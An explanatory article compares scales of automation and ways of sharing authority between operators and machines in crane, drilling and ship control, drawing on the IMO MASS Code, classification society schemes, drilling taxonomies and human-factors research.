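# Levels of automation and shared authority in crane, drilling and ship control

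## What do the operators of cranes, drilling rigs and ships control?

People have traditionally controlled cranes, drilling rigs and ships from a cab, a drill floor or a bridge. Over the past decades, owners have automated parts of this work, so that machines carry out functions that people would otherwise perform. Some systems only advise the operator. Others choose and carry out actions within set limits while a person watches, sometimes from a control room on land. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), its term for ships that can operate to varying degrees without human interaction. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code is non-mandatory and took effect on 1 July.

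To control a crane, drilling rig or ship, someone gathers information, works out what it means, decides what to do and does it, then checks the result and repeats the process. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, argued that designers can automate each of these four stages separately and to different extents. A radar, for example, gathers information for an officer who still does the judging and steering. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) uses the same four stages to define a "control action". Engineers have also drawn up numbered scales for how much the machine does, but both the stages and the scales are hard to interpret without some knowledge of the work, which differs considerably between the three industries.

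### Moving a load that swings

A crane operator picks up a load, carries it across a building site or a container yard and puts it down in an exact place. The levers do not move the load directly. They move the point from which it hangs, and the load follows late, as a pendulum. For small swings, one full swing takes

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length of the rope and g the acceleration of gravity. A load on 20 metres of rope therefore needs about nine seconds to swing out and back. An operator who brakes at the wrong point of that cycle makes the swing larger, and one who brakes at the right point takes it out. In its rules for cranes in construction, OSHA (2011), the US regulator of workplace safety, requires operators to turn the crane slowly enough that the load does not swing out beyond the radius at which they can control it.

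Crane operators get some of their information from other people. According to Cranes Today, the person directing the lift tells the operator each load's weight, path and destination, and checks with the operator that the load is within the crane's rated capacity. If the operator cannot see the load's path or landing place, OSHA requires a signal person, who directs the movement with hand, voice or sound signals.

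The crane operator has to judge whether the crane will stay up, whether the load will stay on, and who or what is in the way. *Lifting operations*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the crane collapsing and the load falling as the two principal hazards on construction sites. It also lists people being struck by moving loads, contact with overhead conductors, and cranes hitting each other.

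### Drilling a hole that nobody can see

The driller controls a string of steel pipe, often kilometres long, with a bit at the bottom. From the rig floor, the driller sets how fast a winch (the draw-works) raises or lowers the string, how fast a motor at the top (the top drive) turns it, and how fast the pumps push drilling fluid, or mud, down through the pipe. The mud carries the cuttings back up through the annulus, the gap between the pipe and the rock.

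The mud has a second job, which is to keep the well under control by its pressure. In simplified form, the driller has to satisfy this condition along the whole stretch of open rock:

pore pressure < ρgh + Δp < fracture pressure

Here ρ is the density of the mud, h the vertical depth and Δp the extra pressure from friction as the mud flows up the annulus. If the pressure falls below the lower limit, formation fluid enters the well. This is called a kick, and it can become a blowout if the crew does not contain it. If the pressure rises above the upper limit, the rock cracks. Some rock also caves in even when the pressure is above the pore pressure, which narrows the window further. All the driller's controls disturb the balance. Faster pumping raises Δp, pulling the pipe up lowers the pressure below it, and pushing the pipe down raises that pressure.

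Most of the drilling process happens out of sight. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (2021), a paper from the Norwegian Research Centre, notes that nearly all real-time measurements come from the top of the well and that data from the bottom are very sparse. Many rigs receive the bottom data as pressure pulses through the mud, which are too slow to warn the crew in time that debris is blocking the annulus. The crew then has to rely on pump pressure at the surface, which also rises when the blockage is inside the pipe and harmless to the rock. The crew also has to partly infer the position of the bit, because a long drill string stretches and its top can move some way before the bottom does.

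So the driller, or a computer replacing the driller, works from a model and corrects it. The Norwegian group uses a correction factor for flow resistance in the annulus. The factor equals one when the hole is as expected. A rise may mean an obstruction, and a fall may mean that the hole has washed out and become wider than planned.

For each stand, the length of pipe that the crew adds at one time, there are choices to make. Should the pumps come up to speed in one step or in several? Should the string start turning early, to help loosen mud that has stiffened while it stood still, although it may have to stop again for a survey of the hole's direction? Is it worth moving the pipe up and down to clear cuttings before going on? Drilling too fast leaves cuttings behind in the hole, and drilling too slowly leaves bare rock unsupported for longer, so caution in the everyday sense does not settle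 the matter. The researchers write the trade-off as an estimate of the time needed to finish a section of the well by a series of actions A:

Δt(A) = Σ t(a) + Σ P(e) · t_m(e)

The first sum is the time the actions take. The second adds up, for each kind of trouble e, its probability multiplied by the time needed to fix it. A good driller makes something like this estimate mentally, although nobody knows the probabilities very well.

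Handling pipe on the rig floor is a different and much more visible job. *Drilling automation*, on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' PetroWiki, separates rig automation, which covers machinery at the surface, from drilling automation, which covers the whole process from planning the well to what happens at the bit.

### Keeping a ship on course and clear of others

The officer of the watch, who has charge of the bridge for some hours at a time, has two main tasks, avoiding collisions and monitoring the voyage, according to Margareta Lützhöft and Thomas Porathe's chapter in Lützhöft and Earthy's *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping* (2024). These tasks can conflict, since a turn that avoids another ship may lead into shallow water.

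The officer builds a mental picture of the surroundings from the view out of the window, the radar, the electronic chart, weather forecasts and the signals by which ships broadcast their identity and position. On a quiet passage, an autopilot usually holds the heading or follows the planned track. The officer meanwhile keeps plans ready for a breakdown on board, and works out evasive manoeuvres under the international collision regulations when traffic requires them.

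Automation has gone further in the engine room than on the bridge. Shipbuilders now design engine rooms to run unattended for periods, with a monitoring system that calls an engineer when something is abnormal. As on the bridge, people remain the backup, and they can still operate the valves by handwheel.

The IMO's MASS Code divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoidance of collision and grounding, and execution and monitoring of the route. It allows any of these to be autonomous or remotely operated while the others are not. These divisions match the four stages only loosely, and operators do not always go through the stages in order. A driller may lift and lower the string only to feel the friction in the hole, and OSHA requires crane operators to raise a very heavy load a few inches to test the brakes before continuing the lift. In both cases the operator acts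 to get information, which makes it awkward to give the sensing to a machine and leave the acting to a person.

### How the three tasks differ

A swinging load can hit someone within seconds. A ship's crew on the open ocean often has much longer to react. In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) think that a system with a good long-range radar might be able to give its crew 20 minutes' warning in fair weather. Crews can't count on that much warning in a crowded strait. Problems in a well develop at several speeds at once. Starting the pumps too hard can crack the rock almost immediately, cuttings build up more slowly, and an unsupported hole may deteriorate over a much longer period.

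Of the three, the crane is the easiest to measure. Its designers can put sensors on the hook, the ropes and the rails, and in a fenced yard they can also control who comes near. A ship's sensors show fairly well where other vessels are, but not what their officers intend. The well is the hardest to measure, for the reasons already given, and more computing power alone does not supply the missing measurements.

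Cranes, drilling rigs and ships rank in a different order by the number of other people involved. A driller works with a large crew and several companies, but nobody else is steering a drill string through the same hole. Around a crane there are workers on foot and sometimes other cranes. VolkerFitzpatrick's *Lifting Operations* (2025), a British contractor's manual, provides for a crane coordinator to plan and direct the sequence of movements where several cranes work close together. Ships at sea have no such coordinator. Each has its own master, and an officer must predict what people on other ships will do while they are trying to predict the officer's actions.

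The most important difference for automation is probably what happens when the machine stops. A yard crane can usually stop, and stopping is then a sensible response to nearly any doubt. But the load may still be hanging there. HSE's *Planning and organising lifting operations* advises treating the area under a load that stays suspended for a significant period as a danger zone and restricting access to it.

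Conditions in a well, by contrast, keep changing when drilling stops. Mud stiffens when the pumps stop, which keeps the cuttings from sinking, but a careless restart then sends a surge of pressure down the hole. The rock also stays exposed, and the pipe may stick. During a kick, switching off the pumps removes the friction term Δp from the balance above and so lowers the pressure that was holding back the formation fluid, so someone must also close the well. A ship keeps moving for some distance after its engines stop, then drifts with wind and current, and may be in another vessel's path.

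For these reasons IMO asks for more than a stop button. Designers have to define one or more fallback states, which the ship enters when it can no longer stay within its stated capabilities and limits, and show that these states do not create an intolerable risk. Rødseth and Wennersberg note that a fallback state is generally not the state with the lowest risk. The Norwegian researchers describe similar safe modes for drilling. When automation fails, it should leave the well in a condition that will not get worse straight away, so that a driller who may have lost track of events has time to take over.

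### Who traditionally has the say

Authority is the permission to make a decision or carry out an action, even against someone else's wishes. In Britain, HSE expects a crane supervisor to direct the lift according to the agreed method and to have authority to stop it, while the signaller guides the individual movements. In the United States, OSHA gives the operator authority to stop and refuse a load whenever there is a safety concern, until a qualified person has determined that the lift is safe. The operator must also obey a stop signal from anyone. Almost anyone on a lifting site can therefore stop a lift, but only a few people can allow it to continue. This rule has little downside where stopping is safe, but it would be reckless on a ship's bridge.

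The three most important people on an offshore rig often have different employers. The driller, who normally works for the drilling contractor, operates the controls. The offshore installation manager is in charge of the installation and everyone on it. The oil company paying for the well has a representative, whom crews call the company man, who gives instructions on how the drilling programme should proceed. Under industry practice, the driller can generally close the well at the signs of a kick without asking either of them first.

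Ships have the simplest arrangement. The master commands, and the officer of the watch runs the bridge on the master's behalf and calls the master when in doubt. IMO keeps this in the MASS Code, where several masters may succeed one another during a voyage but only one is responsible at any given time. (The master's legal duties are a larger subject.)

### Three questions that get confused

People who call machines "autonomous" often confuse how much the machine decides, where the person is, and who answers for the result. The IMO did this in 2018, when it reviewed its existing rules using four "degrees of autonomy" that, as Rødseth and Wennersberg observe, combined the amount of automation with where the operators were. Since then, declarations asking for a vessel's degree of autonomy have caused uncertainty over entirely conventional ships, Crossley (2026) reports in *Maritime Autonomous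 Surface Ships (MASS)*, written for the ship insurer West P&I.

In describing how much a machine decides, "automation" is a broader term than "autonomy". An autopilot that holds a heading is automation, but IMO reserves "autonomous" for processes or equipment designed and verified to determine control actions, under specified conditions, without human intervention. Rødseth and Wennersberg, who use a closely related definition, illustrate the difference with a single autopilot. In waters with obstacles, the officer must keep checking that the course is safe, so the autopilot is only automatic. If there is no obstacle ahead for long enough, the officer can leave it alone, and within that limit it is autonomous. It is also autonomous among obstacles if an anti-collision radar reliably alerts the officer in good time. The autopilot steers the same way in all three situations, but it counts as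 autonomous only when there is good reason to trust it unwatched.

The Norwegian drilling researchers use a different definition and call a system autonomous if it can also respond to unexpected situations. This is closer to the everyday meaning of the word, but it is hard to test because nobody can list unexpected situations in advance. With IMO's wording, designers at least know what to prove and regulators know what to ask for.

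The operator's location does not determine how much of the work is automated or whether anyone is watching the system. Remote operation means operating a machine from outside it, so a person in a port office who drives every movement of a yard crane by joystick is operating it remotely, even though almost none of the work is automated. A system can also run unwatched on a ship while a full crew sleeps below. Rødseth and Wennersberg conclude that location changes only how long the operator needs to respond. This is right as a point about definitions, but it understates how distance affects the work. Shipping Australia's *Inside the MASS Code* describes crews who "felt the ship" and answered alarms in the same physical space, and a camera does not give an operator ashore all of that.

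The last question is who is responsible, meaning who must answer for the outcome. Responsibility can stay with a person who did not take the action. Under the States of Guernsey's guidance on lifting, for example, the "appointed person" for a lift may delegate duties to others but retains responsibility for the operation. Authority can move without responsibility, even to a machine. In the Norwegian drilling system, if the driller asks for a pumping rate that could fracture the rock, the software sends the pumps a lower one. The software has authority over the driller on that point, but nobody would hold it accountable for a ruined well.

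IMO's MASS Code mostly keeps these matters separate. A description of how a ship operates must identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which human or software "agents" perform them, who supervises, and where each agent is located. However, the code uses "responsible" in two senses. It defines an agent as a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions", and it also requires a human master who is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation. Software can be responsible in the sense of being assigned a task, but only the master is accountable for the outcome. When nobody is on board, the master may be working from an office ashore.

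## What do levels of automation measure?

Numbered scales of automation began with undersea work. In the 1970s, offshore jobs were taking divers to the limits of safe depth, and no computer could do an unfamiliar underwater task by itself. It was more practical to keep a person in charge of a teleoperator, a vehicle or mechanical arm controlled from a distance, and give a computer parts of the work. For example, an operator could record the movements that take a nut off a bolt, then leave the computer to repeat them until the nut came free. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could divide such work and described the possible divisions as ten levels.

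### The ten levels

The scale has circulated in several wordings. ABS's *Advisory on Autonomous Functionality*, from the American Bureau of Shipping, gives a common one, which in short runs as follows:

1. The computer gives no help. The person makes all decisions and takes all actions.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
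5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything, acts, and ignores the person.

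The levels do not all measure the same thing, so they are not equal steps on one scale. From level 2 to level 4, the person sees fewer and fewer options. At level 5 the computer waits for the person to agree before it acts, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects. From level 7 upwards the computer already does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person is told about it, so a mechanical arm may move exactly the same way at level 7 as at level 9.

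The level numbers do little more than rank degrees of automation. Level 8 is not twice as automated as level 4, and an average of the levels of a ship's systems has no clear meaning.

The wording of the levels also differs between versions. Ørnulf Jan Rødseth, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, used another version in a 2018 paper printed in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. At level 1 of that version, the person does the whole job only up to the point of turning it over to a computer to implement, so even the lowest level includes some automation. At level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas the ABS version allows only a "restricted amount of time". The difference is large for an officer who has to check the radar before answering.

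### A level for each stage

Nearly all of the ten levels concern choosing an action and carrying it out. They have little to do with how the machine gathers information or works out what it means. If each of the four stages of control has its own level, as Parasuraman and colleagues proposed, the result is a profile instead of a number:

(acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, acting)

A radar that tracks other ships and warns of a close approach would rate roughly high on gathering and analysing information and low on deciding and acting. An autopilot that holds a heading is low on deciding, since the officer chooses the heading, and high on acting. It is hard to say which is more automated on the single scale, and there is no need to rank them.

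Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a design tool. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing them. Their main test was therefore the effect on the operator, including mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Their secondary tests were the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

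The four stages come from a simplified account of how people think. In PetroWiki's explanation for drillers, a person senses, then perceives and holds information in working memory, then decides, then selects a response. Sensing includes choosing where to point the senses, so a driller who moves the pipe to feel the friction in the hole can be described as sensing, although the machinery is still performing an action.

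Endsley and Kaber had taken a similar approach a year earlier in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They defined intermediate levels of automation by which functions the person and the machine each performed, such as monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Designers had usually given a task to one or the other, and Endsley and Kaber hoped that intermediate levels would keep the operator involved.

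### The scales for ships

The US National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reproduces the four degrees of autonomy from the IMO's 2018 regulatory scoping exercise, a review of its rules. At degree one, seafarers on board operate a ship that has automated processes and decision support. At degree two, people control the ship from another location, but seafarers are on board. Degree three differs only in having no seafarers on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

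A British industry code of practice defines six "levels of control", which the National Academies reproduce. At level 0, "manned", operators aboard control the vessel. At level 1, "operated", a person makes every decision and is in direct contact with the vessel by radio or cable. At level 2, "directed", the vessel can suggest actions but acts only on command or with permission. At level 3, "delegated", it announces what it intends to do and acts unless the operator objects within a certain time. At level 4, "monitored", it decides, acts and reports. At level 5, "autonomous", it acts without notifying anybody.

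Other scales come from classification societies, the bodies that set technical standards for ships and certify that ships meet them. ABS, which is one of these, has three classes above manual operation, and defines them by who performs each stage:

| Class | Monitoring | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart | Machine | Machine | Human | Human |
| Semi-autonomous | Machine | Machine | Human or machine | Human or machine |
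| Autonomous | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

ABS applies the classes to functions, not to whole ships. Even in the autonomous class, people supervise the system and can override it. This is hard to reconcile with the ten-level scale that ABS uses as the baseline for its own, because at the top level of that scale the computer acts without regard to human input.

Bureau Veritas, a French classification society, published five degrees of automation in 2019, again with a column for each stage. At A0, a person controls all functions. At A1, the system suggests, and the person decides and acts. At A2, the system starts the action, but the person must confirm it. At A3 and A4, the system performs all four stages, always informing the person at A3 but only in an emergency at A4. A separate column shows whether anyone is on board, so the scale doesn't mix crewing with automation as the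 IMO's degrees do.

A 2016 Lloyd's Register procedure defines seven levels, from AL0 (manual) to AL6 (fully autonomous and unsupervised). At AL1 and AL2 the system supports decisions, using only data from the ship at AL1 and also data from elsewhere at AL2. At AL3 a person takes an active part in decisions and actions. At AL4 the system decides and acts while an operator supervises and can override high-impact decisions. At AL5 people rarely supervise the system.

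### Placing one turn on the scales

Suppose a ship's collision-avoidance function detects a vessel on a crossing course. It proposes a turn to starboard and shows the officer of the watch a one-minute countdown. The ship will turn unless the officer presses a button to keep the current heading.

| Scale | Place of the function | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels | Level 6 | The machine acts unless the person objects |
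| IMO | Degree one, with the officer on board | Where the people are |
| UK code | Level 3, "delegated" | The operator can object for a set time |
| ABS | Semi-autonomous or autonomous | Whether a veto is part of the decision |
| Bureau Veritas | Between A2 and A3 | The system waits, but nobody has to confirm |
| Lloyd's Register | AL4, most likely | The officer can override a high-impact decision |

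The ten levels and the UK code agree because both account for vetoes. But the officer is on board, so on a literal reading of the UK code the vessel may still be "manned" and at level 0.

None of Bureau Veritas's levels fits this function. A2 requires a person to confirm the action, which this function does not. It also falls outside A3, where the system acts without waiting for a human reaction, because it waits one minute. A surveyor would have to choose between the two levels, and that choice would determine whether the officer or the machine is recorded as having authority over the turn.

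The function fits either of two ABS classes. The advisory's comparison with the ten levels, as the National Academies report it, puts a time-limited veto under semi-autonomy. But ABS's *Autonomous and Remote-Control Functions* (2021) defines a semi-autonomous function as one with "human dependency" in the decision or the action. The ship will turn even if the officer has fainted, so by this definition the function looks autonomous. The comparison is also inexact one level lower, where it puts a computer that acts on approval in the "smart" class, although in the table of stages the human performs the action in that class.

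The IMO's degree is the least informative here. If the designer removed the veto or required the officer to approve every turn, the ship would stay at degree one, as long as the crew still operated it. It would move to degree two or three if the officer controlled it from an office ashore, even with the same software. The degrees are reasonable for the IMO's purpose, which was to review rules about crews, but they poorly describe what a collision-avoidance function is allowed to do.

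### How drilling engineers count

The drilling industry also adopted the four stages. A joint project with links to the International Association of Drilling Contractors and a technical section of the Society of Petroleum Engineers wrote a roadmap for automating drilling, according to *Directional Drilling Automation Human Factors and Automated Decision Making*. The project team sees value even in partial automation, according to *Drilling-Systems Automation Roadmap Improves Decision Making* in the society's Journal of Petroleum Technology, so a system that stops short of the top of the scale has not necessarily failed.

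The roadmap uses the Levels of Automation Taxonomy. JPT's *Automation-Adoption Approach Maps Human/System Interaction* (2019) describes its nine points, which run from fully manual work to full automation. At the lower levels in between, the system supports a person, and at the higher ones, a person oversees the system. In steering a curved well, for example, instruments may measure the direction of the bit and software may recommend a correction, while a specialist still decides whether to make it and the rig's control system carries it out. The taxonomy can show that the decision is the only step a person still performs. Drilling engineers had an earlier ten-level scale that drew on Endsley and Kaber's work.

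Neither of these scales takes much account of how difficult the job is. John de Wardt, a drilling consultant, had a related complaint. In JPT's *What you need to know about automation vs autonomy*, he recalls seeing many articles and company publications about "autonomous" systems that were, in his view, nothing of the kind. He and five colleagues then wrote a paper for the society, SPE 217754, with a different approach. de Wardt, Cayeux and colleagues, in *Taxonomy Describing Levels of Autonomous Drilling Systems*, put numbers on ten traits:

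- environment complexity and problem complexity
- mission, risk management and dynamic planning
- situational awareness, decision-making and execution
- learning from experience and interaction with other agents

A system that drills by a fixed procedure through a uniform, well-known formation might perform all four stages without help and so reach the top of the nine-point scale, but it would presumably score poorly on environment complexity, planning and learning.

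De Wardt and his colleagues allow an autonomous system to work with human operators, but it must keep independent authority to make and carry out decisions. Eric Cayeux, one of the six, stated this more strongly in *Annual seminar 2023* (2023), a report from the Norwegian drilling research centre DigiWells, where he said that the system decides for itself whether and how to use outside advice. A driller's veto fits poorly with this view, because a system that has to obey a veto is not independent in that decision. ABS allows for human override in its highest class, so a ship system could count as autonomous when a drilling system with the same override would not.

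Scoring ten traits has its own difficulty. Anyone who wants a single result has to combine them, for instance as

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the score for each trait and wᵢ its weight. Two quite different systems can reach the same total, and the person who sets the weights decides how far a talent for learning can make up for poor risk management. The ten scores are more useful if they stay separate.

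Some people in drilling prefer less detail. At the same seminar, Erlend Wersland of the oil company Equinor said his company uses the car industry's classification, in which each higher level requires less operator control.

### Cranes and the car scale

Crane manufacturers tend to describe their products with their own step models, which usually run from operator assistance through remote operation to automatic operation. Such a model may help a buyer compare two cranes from one maker, but it is much less useful for comparing cranes from different makers. A step called "remote operation" also mixes the operator's location with the amount of automation.

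The nearest independent work covers broader groups of machinery. *Towards a Standard Taxonomy for Levels of Automation in Heavy-Duty Mobile Machinery* reports that this industry has no commonly accepted scale, and that companies adapt SAE J3016, the scale for cars. That scale runs from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, where the vehicle does all the driving everywhere. The important change is between levels 2 and 3. The driver must stay fully alert at level 2, but at level 3 must be ready to take over within a specified time.

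The car scale covers driving, but heavy machines also handle material, and on a crane the driving is often the easy part. Suppose a yard crane travels to the right row and positions its trolley by itself, and a person in a control room then lowers the container onto a truck. A single level for this crane would hide the fact that the landing is much less automated than the travel, even though someone standing by the truck is most likely to get hurt during the landing.

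TRL's *Connected Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework*, a British scheme for construction machinery, rates each stage of information processing separately instead of assigning one combined level. TRL's practical reasons are that construction plant does a very wide range of work and that owners often add new equipment to old machines. Adding cameras to an excavator, for example, improves only its ability to gather information, and separate ratings can show this.

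### The case against a single number

Like the yard crane, most large machines have functions at different levels of automation. Under the UK code, levels of control may differ between functions on the same ship. In Drilling Contractor's *New taxonomy incorporates drilling-specific complexities into automated systems* (2024), de Wardt describes drilling automation as many agents and components working at different levels of automation. A ship with an unattended engine room and a fully manned bridge has no overall level unless somebody picks the highest, the lowest or an average, and each of these would mislead someone.

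The significance of a level of automation also depends on the conditions in which the system works. Rødseth observes that a thermostat is arguably fully autonomous, since it keeps a room at a constant temperature without help, but this is an easy task. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) quotes several definitions from the defence world, including a 2007 statement by Huang and colleagues that autonomy "cannot be separated from its context of mission and environmental complexity". Operating a ship at a high level of automation in an empty ocean may be less of an achievement than operating one at a middling level in a busy strait.

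The level can also change from moment to moment. Under the IMO's scheme, a ship may operate at more than one degree during a single voyage. In a talk on drilling, Ornaes described the division of work as depending on both the phase of the operation and the level of management. A driller may let the computer control the pumps while drilling ahead, then take back control during a connection. A change to the drilling plan may need someone else's approval.

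A single scale from human to machine also wrongly suggests that the person loses whatever the machine gains. A crane system that damps the swing of the load takes over part of the work, yet it gives the operator more control over where the load goes.

Some critics doubt that levels predict much about people, even when engineers apply them to one function at a time. David Kaber, co-author of the 1999 scale, came to argue that levels may be a poor guide to how operators behave and how well the whole system performs. More automation can make operators complacent or willing to settle for a merely adequate solution, in ways that a level does not capture. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed. They accepted that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and they wanted researchers to study problems in real operating environments instead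 of artificial laboratory tasks.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the model of stages and levels that he had helped to create. He argued that designers could still use it, and that simpler or more elaborate versions could meet some of Kaber's concerns. His argument does not establish whether the model's predictions hold on a real ship's bridge or rig floor.

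Still, a scale has to do less in a specification than in psychology. A buyer who orders a function with a one-minute veto has said what the machine must do, whether or not anyone can predict how officers will use the minute. "Level 6" is shorthand for part of that order, and it works as long as both sides use the same scale and the conditions and time limit are stated with it. ABS asks for something similar in its advisory, where designers map each system by method of control, phase of operation and autonomy level. Using the level as one entry in a table seems best, and most of the objections above don't apply to it because they concern a single number for the whole machine.

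Rødseth thinks one scale is unlikely to serve every purpose, even for a single type of vehicle, and cites a 2016 survey that examined 14 classification schemes.

### SINTEF's three factors

Rødseth proposes describing an autonomous ship by the complexity of its operations, its degree of automation and the presence of its operators. He started from an American framework for unmanned systems, whose factors were mission complexity, environmental difficulty and independence from humans. He merged the first two and split the third into how much the automation can do and where the people are.

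For the complexity of operations, he borrows the term "operational design domain" from the car standard, though he applies it to the whole ship and its support systems, which is closer to what the IMO now calls an operational envelope. The designer lists the geography, traffic, weather, communications and other constraints that the ship must be able to cope with, including the failures that the designer expects. Together these define a set of situations O, which has two parts:

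O = O_AC ∪ O_OE

In O_AC the automation normally controls the ship, and in O_OE only a human operator does. Any situation outside O calls for a fallback.

The degree of automation depends on how far the ship needs a person at the controls:

- **DA0, operator controlled:** The person must be at the controls and aware of the situation at all times.
- **DA1, automatic:** The person may leave for a while, using his or her own judgement. On an automated fjord crossing in good weather and light traffic, that might be several minutes.
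- **DA2, partial autonomy:** The automation can do more, but nobody has defined its limits, so the person must still judge how much attention it needs.
- **DA3, constrained autonomy:** The system has defined limits and alerts the person in time to take over.
- **DA4, fully autonomous:** Nobody has to be at the controls at any time.

These degrees do not match the ten levels one to one. Levels 1 to 4 all fall under DA0, because a person still has to be there to decide. Level 5 covers both DA1 and DA2, and DA3 corresponds to the veto at level 6. Levels 7 to 10 all fall under DA4, because no person is needed for the decision, however much the computer reports.

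But the ship in the earlier example gives its officer only one minute's warning. An officer who has left the bridge cannot get back, look at the radar and judge the turn in that time, so by Rødseth's test the function does not belong in DA3. It might belong there with a 15-minute warning, so the classification depends on the length of the countdown, which the other ship scales do not include.

Rødseth uses a short code to describe the presence of operators. L stands for people on the ship and R for people in a remote centre. Each letter is followed by a number: 0 for nobody, 1 for on call, 2 for at the control position but not steering, and 3 for in control. A star marks who is in charge. An ordinary bridge today is L3\*R0. An unmanned ship with a supervisor ashore, who may be watching other ships as well, is L0R2\*. The codes take some care to apply, as Rødseth's paper gives an engine room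 that runs unattended for periods as L1R3\* in the text but L1\*R2 in a table, which puts different people in charge.

SINTEF researchers later widened the approach in *A taxonomy for autonomy in industrial autonomous mobile robots* (2020), which covers automated mining trucks as well as merchant ships. The IMO has also moved away from giving each ship a single degree of autonomy, and its MASS Code describes a ship by its modes of operation. Such descriptions no longer rank ships by autonomy. If one ship runs unattended on the open sea and another can handle a crowded harbour but needs an officer at hand, describing them by three factors shows how they differ but not which is more autonomous.

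## In what ways can a person and a machine share authority?

Automation scales often leave unclear whose choice prevails when the person and the machine disagree, and what happens if the person does nothing. The second matters as much as the first because operators get distracted, fall ill or look at the wrong screen. The table shows both for six common arrangements. One ship, rig or crane may use several at once.

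| Arrangement | If they disagree | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | The person prevails | Nothing comes of the advice |
| It acts after approval | The person prevails | The machine does not act |
| It acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time | The person prevails by objecting in time | The machine acts |
| It acts, and the person can override it | The machine prevails until the person steps in | The machine carries on |
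| It enforces a protective limit | The machine prevails at the limit | The limit stays in force |
| It hands control back | The person prevails when asking for control, but cannot make the machine continue beyond its competence | The machine enters a fallback state, if it has one |

### Advice, approval and veto

An advisory system leaves all the deciding and acting to the person. An officer of the watch who is advised to turn to avoid another vessel has to notice the advice, compare it with the radar and the view from the window, and change course. The officer can always overrule the advice, but if they miss it or wrongly reject it, the ship keeps heading towards the other vessel and could be lost in a collision.

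When the machine acts after approval, the person only has to check its proposal, which is less work but easy to do badly. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. That person is present and could refuse, but adds nothing to the decision. A useful approver needs to know why the machine proposes the action and needs time to look for problems with it.

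A system with a veto may have the same screen and the same button. The difference is that silence means no under approval and yes under a veto. Suppose a proposed action is wrong with probability p. Let W be the cost of carrying out a wrong action and M the cost of missing a right one. When nobody answers, a veto does less harm on average than approval if

pW < (1 − p)M

For a crane about to lift a load, M may be a few minutes' delay and W somebody's life, so approval is the better default. For a ship minutes from a collision, M is very large, so a veto makes more sense. Designers seldom know these numbers well, but they still choose a default, and the inequality shows what they are assuming.

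A veto gives an operator control only if there is time to notice the machine's proposal, understand it and object. With less time, the machine makes the decision, even if the procedure assigns it to the operator. Rødseth and Wennersberg, however, hold that an operator with a veto is still in control, and that the function is therefore not autonomous.

### Override and protective limits

With an override, the machine is already steering, pumping or lifting when the person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and take over. Taking over does not undo what the machine has already done. Someone also has to keep watching a process that usually goes well, which Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, consider an extremely poor use of human capability.

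The machine may also take control from the person. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars and trucks, the automation could start emergency braking when the driver would have reacted too late. Because the law required it, the designers let the driver take control back, even though the driver was less able than the automation at that moment.

A protective limit lets the machine override the operator. For example, the Norwegian drilling software lowers an excessive pumping rate, so the driller can choose only rates below the limit. The driller needs to know that the limit exists and when it is acting. Otherwise, a driller who asks for more flow and sees hardly any change in pressure might look for the cause in the well.

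According to Inagaki and Sheridan, whether the human should have final authority depends on the context, because human capabilities are limited and authority is tied to responsibility. Their point is strongest where a person cannot react fast enough or cannot observe the quantity that matters, such as the pressure at the bottom of a well. Designers of automation, however, often start from the principle that the human must have final authority.

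The case for a limit that the operator cannot override is weaker when the operator knows something the machine cannot detect. Suppose a ship's engine shuts down to protect itself from overheating while the current is carrying the ship towards rocks. The master would ruin the engine to save the ship, and so disagrees with the engineers who set the limit, possibly years earlier and without knowing about the rocks. The designer can provide a bypass, perhaps one that needs a second person's consent, but a crew under pressure may then use it when the limit is right.

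### Handing control back

An operator may ask for control, for instance to steer the ship into a harbour. This is fairly easy because the operator chooses the moment and can prepare for it. Taking over is much harder when the machine gives up control because it is nearing the limits of what it can handle.

Frizell and Weir, who write mainly about warships, see two problems with such a handover. It tends to come at short notice and in the worst situations, because those are the ones the automation cannot handle. The operator may not have followed events, may be out of practice and may have a different main duty. On a ship with many automated systems, the operator may even take a while to find out which one needs intervention.

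A planned handover is easier than a sudden one. When an automated car nears the end of the roads where it may drive itself, the driver has time to catch up, and the car can pull over if the driver is not ready. But battle damage comes without warning, so Frizell and Weir would if possible avoid any arrangement on a warship in which the automation has control and a person must be able to step in. They base this view on reasoning and a comparison with cars, not on trials at sea. It probably applies less to merchant ships, whose crews usually know hours ahead when they will reach a harbour.

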